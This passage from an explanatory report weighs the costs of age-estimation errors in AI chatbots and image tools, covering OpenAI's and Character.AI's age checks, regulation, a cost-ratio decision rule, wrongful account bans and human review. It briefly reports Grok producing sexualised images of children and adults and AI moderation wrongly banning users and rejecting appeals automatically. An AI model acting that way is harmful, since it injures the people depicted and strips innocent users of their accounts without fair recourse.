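OpenAI postponed the feature several times and put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) cites the company's wish for long-term research into sexual conversations and emotional attachment, along with objections from staff and investors. Torney has also linked the decision to the age-prediction errors, but the reports don't show how much the errors influenced it. In September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotic requests. For now, a minor who gets the adult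 version of ChatGPT doesn't get the adult mode that OpenAI had planned.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, applies a stricter rule. After several lawsuits alleging that it endangered children, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. Australia's eSafety also lists the ban in its guidance on the service.

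Character.AI's checks resemble ChatGPT's and use the same supplier, Persona. PiunikaWeb, citing a Character.AI employee's Reddit post, reports that the company first predicts age from behaviour and immediately moves anyone who seems to be under 18 to the restricted version. Users who object can send Persona a selfie, and if that is inconclusive, the next step is a government ID.

Without published error rates for either service, nobody outside the companies can tell which one sorts its users better. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses more on Character.AI, because they lose the main thing the service offers, while on ChatGPT they can still ask most questions. The services may also make the same mistakes because they share a supplier, Persona. Estimators tend to misjudge the same face in the same direction, so a 17-year-old who passes Persona's selfie check for one service may well pass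 it for the other.

### What the law accepts

*AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that chatbot companies need age checks that are effective, work at scale and fit regional rules. Those rules differ mainly in how much they let companies decide.

| Place | Main rule | What counts as adequate |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Online Safety Act 2023 | "Highly effective" checks for pornography. The regulator Ofcom's 2025 guidance accepts facial estimation and ID matching, but not a user's own statement |
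| Australia | Minimum age of 16 for social media accounts | "Reasonable steps", with no single required method. Platforms can't make government ID the only option |
| EU | Digital Services Act | The Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend verification for pornography and allow estimation for some lower-risk uses |
| California | SB 243, on companion chatbots | Duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The law doesn't prescribe an age check |

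Not all of these rules cover a general chatbot. Australia's age limit and the EU guidelines concern online platforms, and SB 243 applies only to services that meet its definition of a companion chatbot. Ofcom asks for methods that are accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but its guidance sets no maximum miss rate, so a company can't prove compliance just by quoting an average error.

California's wording gives operators a reason not to estimate age, because an operator that never does so might claim not to know that a user is 13. Common Sense Media's test accounts complicate that defence. If a chatbot has correctly stated a user's age in a reply, the operator would have trouble arguing that it had no information, though a court might not treat a model's output as the company's knowledge.

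### Selfies, IDs and privacy

Adults who object to the appeal process have a reasonable complaint, because they have to give another company a picture of their face to correct OpenAI's mistake. TechRadar quotes some who would rather cancel their subscriptions and others who suspect that the selfie is a first step towards compulsory identification.

Defenders of estimation can reply that a selfie reveals less than an ID, because it shows what someone looks like but not their name or exact date of birth. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of verification, and OpenAI receives neither. Users who send an ID may cover its number if their name, date of birth and photograph remain visible.

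The reply is right about the comparison, but the appeal still shares more data than necessary. TechRadar reported that Persona returned only a yes or a no, but according to OpenAI's current help page, OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction. The page gives no deadline for deleting either. Confirmation that the user is 18 or older would be enough to restore the adult version. Users also have to trust Persona to delete their images on time, and after a leak, a face is harder to replace than a card number.

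The behavioural model estimates age from conversation topics and hours of activity, even for people who never appeal or take a selfie. Where verification is available, OpenAI offers it as a way to stop these predictions. Some adults may therefore find a single selfie less intrusive than continued profiling, even if OpenAI has never misjudged their age.

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat every user as a minor until they prove they are an adult. That would close the gap its testers found with the 19-year-old accounts, but it would require hundreds of millions of adults to submit a selfie or an identity document. Persona's accuracy near 18, which now matters mainly to people who appeal, would then matter to every young adult who relied on a selfie.

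## Weighing missed minors against wrongly flagged adults

Treating every ChatGPT user as a minor until they prove otherwise makes sense only if missing a minor is much worse than restricting an adult. How much worse it has to be depends on how likely the user is to be a minor. The restriction matters too, since evidence that justifies refusing an edit may be far too weak to justify closing an account.

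### The decision rule

Suppose there is a probability p that a picture shows a minor. Call the cost of a missed minor Cm and the cost of a wrongly flagged adult Cw. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × Cm, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cw. The operator should therefore restrict when

p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cw

which rearranges to

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

Only the ratio Cm / Cw matters, and calling it k gives the formula from the sky and swimsuit examples. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong flag, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%.

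The rule also applies to users. In the earlier ChatGPT example, a tenth of users were minors, so p is 10% for a user about whom OpenAI knows nothing else. Treating that user as a minor is right if missing a minor is more than nine times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, including the trouble and loss of privacy the adult faces in proving their age.

A ratio of 100 can be reasonable even when the harm could be a sexualised picture of a child, because Cm is an average over every minor the system misses, and most requests to edit children's photographs are harmless. Suppose an operator considers one sexualised picture as bad as 100,000 refused edits, and expects one missed minor in 1,000 to end up in such a picture despite the other safeguards. Cm is then 100 refused edits. If the other safeguards let through ten times as many, Cm would be 1,000 and the cut-off would fall to 0.1%. The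 operator could estimate the one-in-1,000 figure by testing its own system, but would have to make a moral judgement to set the 100,000 figure.

### OpenAI's figures applied to 100,000 uploads

The classifier that OpenAI described in March 2025 detected 97% of photorealistic children and correctly labeled 77.6% of photorealistic adults. Suppose a service runs it on 100,000 uploads that each show one real person, and that every adult not labeled "adult" is labeled "child".

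| | 5% of uploads show minors | 30% of uploads show minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors caught | 4,850 | 29,100 |
| Missed minors | 150 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged adults | 21,280 | 15,680 |
| Adults passed | 73,720 | 54,320 |
| Precision | 19% | 65% |
| Share of passed pictures that show minors | 0.2% | 1.6% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a picture shows a minor by about 4.3 (0.97 / 0.224). At a base rate of 5%, those odds start at 1 to 19, so a flagged picture is still much more likely to show an adult. In OpenAI's test set, where children made up 55% of the photorealistic people, the same calculation gives a precision of 84%.

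Refusing flagged edits can be right even when most of the flags are wrong. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong flag, refusal is justified once the chance that a picture shows a minor exceeds 1%, and for a flagged picture that chance is 19%. The next table adds up the harm from three policies at that ratio, counting each wrongly refused edit as 1.

| Policy | 5% minors | 30% minors |
|---|---|---|
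| Allow every edit | 500,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Refuse the edits that the classifier flags | 36,280 | 105,680 |
| Refuse every edit | 95,000 | 70,000 |

At a base rate of 5%, following the classifier is clearly the best of the three. At 30%, the operator would do better to refuse every edit, because 1.6% of the pictures that pass show minors, above the 1% cut-off. A service popular with teenagers may therefore need a more accurate classifier than one popular with adults, even if both operators weigh the harms the same way.

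With these figures, the label's usefulness also depends on how bad a missed minor is relative to a wrongly flagged adult. At a base rate of 5%, an operator should follow the label if a miss is between about 4.4 and 490 times as bad as a wrong flag. If the ratio is lower, the operator should ignore the classifier, and if it is higher, the operator should refuse everything. At a base rate of 30%, the range is about 0.5 to 60. An operator with access to the classifier's underlying score could do better by choosing its own cut-off.

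The 22.4% error rate for adults is an upper limit, and the true rate may be as low as about 20%. At that rate, the number of wrongly flagged adults in the first column would fall to 19,000, but precision would rise only to 20%.

The test set is a bigger source of doubt. OpenAI warns that the classifier may mistake younger-looking adults for children, so the error rate depends on how many pictures of such adults people upload. If a service mostly received pictures of people in their fifties and the software wrongly flagged only 5% of adults, precision at the 5% base rate would be 51%. On a service used mostly by students, precision could be lower than 19%. Recall also depends on how many of the children are 16 or 17. According to the card for Images 2.5, OpenAI has continuously improved its image checks since 2025, so the example illustrates the effect of base rates better than ChatGPT's current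 performance.

The formula also assigns no loss to a correct flag, even though such a flag can stop a parent from brightening a photograph of her son. Including that loss would make refusing every edit look slightly worse.

### From a refused edit to a police report

The next table keeps the harm of missing a minor at 100 and varies the harm of wrongly flagging an adult. The values are invented, but few people would dispute their order.

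| Response to a flag | Cost if the person is an adult | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Refused edit | 1 | 1% |
| Teen version of a chatbot | 5 | 5% |
| Locked account | 300 | 75% |
| Report to the police | 10,000 | 99% |

A flag that is right 19% of the time justifies either of the first two responses, but even one that is right 65% of the time does not justify locking an account.

Keeping the harm of a missed minor at 100 overstates the case for severe responses. Once the service has refused the edit, locking the account can prevent only what the user might have tried next. If that further harm is rated 10 instead of 100, the cut-off for locking an account rises from 75% to 97%.

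Age is also only part of the evidence for a report. An ordinary photograph of a child isn't evidence of a crime, however high the software's confidence score for the child's age. If a picture has an 80% chance of being sexual and an independent 80% chance of showing a minor, the chance of both is 64%.

An operator can reduce the burden of each wrong flag as well as the number of flags. ChatGPT, for example, lets adults placed in its teen version appeal. Discord, a chat platform, estimates each user's age group from signals such as how long the account has existed, and announced in September 2026 that more than 90% of its users wouldn't be asked to confirm their age. The minority who are asked could still be many people on a large platform.

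### What wrong flags have cost people

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes the best-documented case. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the newspaper calls Mark, photographed his son's genital infection, and the family sent the pictures to their health care provider at a nurse's request. His phone backed them up to Google, whose software flagged them as possible abuse. Two days later Google disabled his account.

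Mark lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company. Without the number and the email address, he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. The police searched his Google data and concluded that he had committed no crime. He sent Google the police report, but the company refused to restore his account. A father in Houston had the same experience while he was buying a house. The police cleared him too, but he never got his account back.

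Two cases can't show how often this happens. Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). At a hypothetical error rate of one in 1,000, Google would have wrongly disabled about 270 accounts that year.

More recent mistakes have affected many people at once. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that Discord wrongly banned over 8,000 users for pictures of things like chessboards and Minecraft inventories. At least one of them reported that Discord had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as CSAM. Discord blamed a bug and has since lifted the bans.

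Users wrongly banned by Meta have struggled to find anyone who could help. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that a Toronto woman lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026, appealed, and was told within minutes that her case was closed. Meta's Oversight Board has also raised due-process concerns about how the company bans accounts (*Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, MediaPost, 2026).

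None of these people was harmed by a wrong age estimate. Google's software correctly identified the two boys as children but misclassified their fathers' reasons for photographing them. The cases are good evidence of how much a locked account or a police report harms an innocent person, which suggests that 300 and 10,000 refused edits are not absurd guesses. But they can't show how often an age estimator would cause such harm.

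### What failed safeguards have cost children

The harm on the other side is at least as well documented. Techdirt reports that after the Grok scandal, police arrested people for using the chatbot to produce CSAM, in some cases because X had reported them. Other people are suing the company over images made without their consent. An arrest may stop the person who made an image, but it can't retrieve the copies, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that such images harm the children in them again each time someone sees them.

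The scale is harder to establish. The CyberTipline, where US companies report suspected abuse, received more than 400,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 4,700 in 2023. But EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cautions that these are tips, not separate victims or images, and that many don't establish what part AI played. The number may also have risen partly because more companies are looking for such material.

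Grok undressed adults as readily as children, so its failure was not mainly one of age estimation either. The images show how bad the outcome can be when safeguards fail, which makes them evidence for the severity figure of 100,000 in the earlier calculation. The figure of one in 1,000 for the share of missed minors who end up in such images is still a guess.

### Who bears each mistake

Complaints and publicity both influence where an operator sets its cut-off, but they have little to do with the actual harm. A customer whose edit is wrongly refused can complain, appeal or leave, while a child in an uploaded photograph is often not the user and may never learn that someone altered it. An operator that relies on complaints to set its cut-off will therefore hear too little about missed minors. Publicity has the opposite effect, because one scandal about a child can hurt a company more than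 thousands of refused edits.

The mistakes also tend to fall repeatedly on the same people. A 23-year-old who looks 16 may have most of her own photographs refused, while a 50-year-old never notices the rule. The formula counts 100 refusals for one person the same as one refusal each for 100 people, although the first seems worse. It also doesn't account for which minors a system misses, so an operator that looked only at the formula's total could accept software that protects older girls far less well than boys.

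Most people who would object to putting these harms on one scale still accept some ratio between them in practice, though perhaps a very high one. If no number of refused edits could outweigh harm to one child, Cm would be infinite and the cut-off would be zero. The service would then have to refuse every picture that might conceivably show a minor, which would in effect be a ban on photo editing that few of them want.

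The objection is stronger for police reports. With a large enough Cm, the formula would justify reporting people who are probably innocent, as long as enough reports led to a real victim. Someone who believes an accusation needs evidence about the particular person will reject that result whatever the totals are. Weighing the harms against each other seems reasonable for small, reversible losses such as a refused edit, but much less so for a police investigation.

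Scanning also reduces the privacy of everyone whose pictures a company checks, including people it classifies correctly. Stratechery's *Rights, Laws, and Google* discusses Mark's case and describes the trade-offs of indiscriminately checking users' private files. Raising or lowering the cut-off doesn't change this loss of privacy, so an operator has to weigh it when deciding whether to scan at all.

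### Graded responses

The different cut-offs suggest that a system should refuse edits automatically on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence for anything the user can't easily undo. OpenAI adopted a version of this in November 2026 for ChatGPT users who try to find abusive material. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT shows a warning that explains the consequences and points to sources of help, and OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. After repeated violations, OpenAI may restrict access for longer and eventually close the account or report the user to the authorities.

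A person who triggers the first warning by mistake loses a conversation and a day's access, which is annoying but recoverable. The warning gives someone with bad intentions a chance to stop, but also to move to another service. Repeated flags are useful evidence only if they don't all come from the same mistake, so ten flags on ten photographs of the same young-looking adult should count for little more than one.

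Runway, which makes a video generator, has stricter penalties but applies them only after human review. According to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*, any violation of its child-safety rules leads to a permanent ban, but staff manually review all flagged content and report what they confirm as CSAM. The company made 516 reports in 2025, or about ten a week. Google's total for 2021 works out at more than 1,600 a day, which would require a much larger team to review manually.

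Software can help reviewers decide what to look at first. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, lists a Google tool that assigns flagged images and videos a review priority. The score determines when a file is reviewed, rather than what happens to its owner. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that published error rates help organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in a human reviewer.

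### What human review adds

The decision rule so far has offered only two choices, to act or not to act. Review is a third, and it matters most where both mistakes are very harmful. Suppose software flags 1,000 sexual images as possibly showing minors, and 190 of them do. Suppose also that a wrong report is as bad as 10,000 refused edits, and that failing to report a real minor is as bad as 100,000, because the report might lead investigators to a child who is still being abused. The rule then favours reporting when the chance that an image shows a minor is above 9%. Here the chance is 19%, so the rule would favour reporting all 1,000 people, even though 810 of the images show adults.

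A reviewer can improve on that. Both reviewers in the next table confirm 90% of the images of minors, but the first confirms 10% of the images of adults and the second confirms 60%.

| Policy | Minors not reported | Adults' images reported | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report nothing | 190 | 0 | 19.0 million |
| Report every flag | 0 | 810 | 8.1 million |
| Report what the first reviewer confirms | 19 | 81 | 2.7 million |
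| Report what the second reviewer confirms | 19 | 486 | 6.8 million |

The first reviewer prevents 729 wrong reports but misses 19 that should be made. The second is probably more realistic for ages near 18, since there is no good evidence that people can tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a photograph. For such pictures, a reviewer needs evidence beyond the face, such as a match with a known abuse image, a statement by the user about the person's age, or other material in the account.

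Automatic reports can also harm children, because investigators who check hundreds of false leads have less time for real victims. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for better reports that take less of investigators' time, and for human review as one of the safeguards. In an early test of OpenAI's abuse classifier, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags. At that rate, a company that reported every such flag without review could have based more than a quarter of its reports on flags that a reviewer would not have confirmed.

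Human review has failed in practice, though. According to The New York Times, a Google moderator would have looked at Mark's photographs before the company reported him. Google said its reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness in them. EFF, a US digital rights group, blamed the employees as well as the algorithm. The reviewers had the photographs but apparently not the messages to the doctor. Looking at the photographs for longer would not have revealed those messages, but asking Mark for an explanation before closing his account might have.

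Reviewers also need the power to reverse a decision. *AI版主出包！Discord坦承審核Bug，大量用戶因無害圖片遭誤封* (楊, 2026) reports that Discord's system was supposed to pause a user's uploads while staff checked a flag. Instead, one bug banned the account immediately, and another kept the ban in place after a reviewer had cleared the user.

A Meta spokesman told The New York Times that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026). More than 60,000 people have nevertheless signed a petition asking Meta to have humans review appeals. Meta's figure may be right on average, but it covers all kinds of mistakes, and a wrongful ban matters more than a wrongly deleted post. The figure also doesn't settle whether people or software should review appeals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*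 that users can often challenge a wrongful ban only through more AI. If the system reviewing the appeal relies on the same evidence as the one that imposed the ban, it is likely to repeat the mistake.

Moderators and investigators can suffer psychologically from looking at abuse images all day, which is a reason to avoid human review where mistakes do little harm. In the 5% example, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 26,130 flagged uploads would need about 218 hours, mostly to look at harmless pictures of adults. The operator could refuse those edits without review and save the reviewers for accounts it is thinking of closing.

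An operator can also soften its severe responses. A company that suspects a user of abuse could block new uploads and sharing while it investigates, but leave the user's email and phone number working. If Google had done that when it wrongly suspected Mark, he would not have lost ten years of correspondence.
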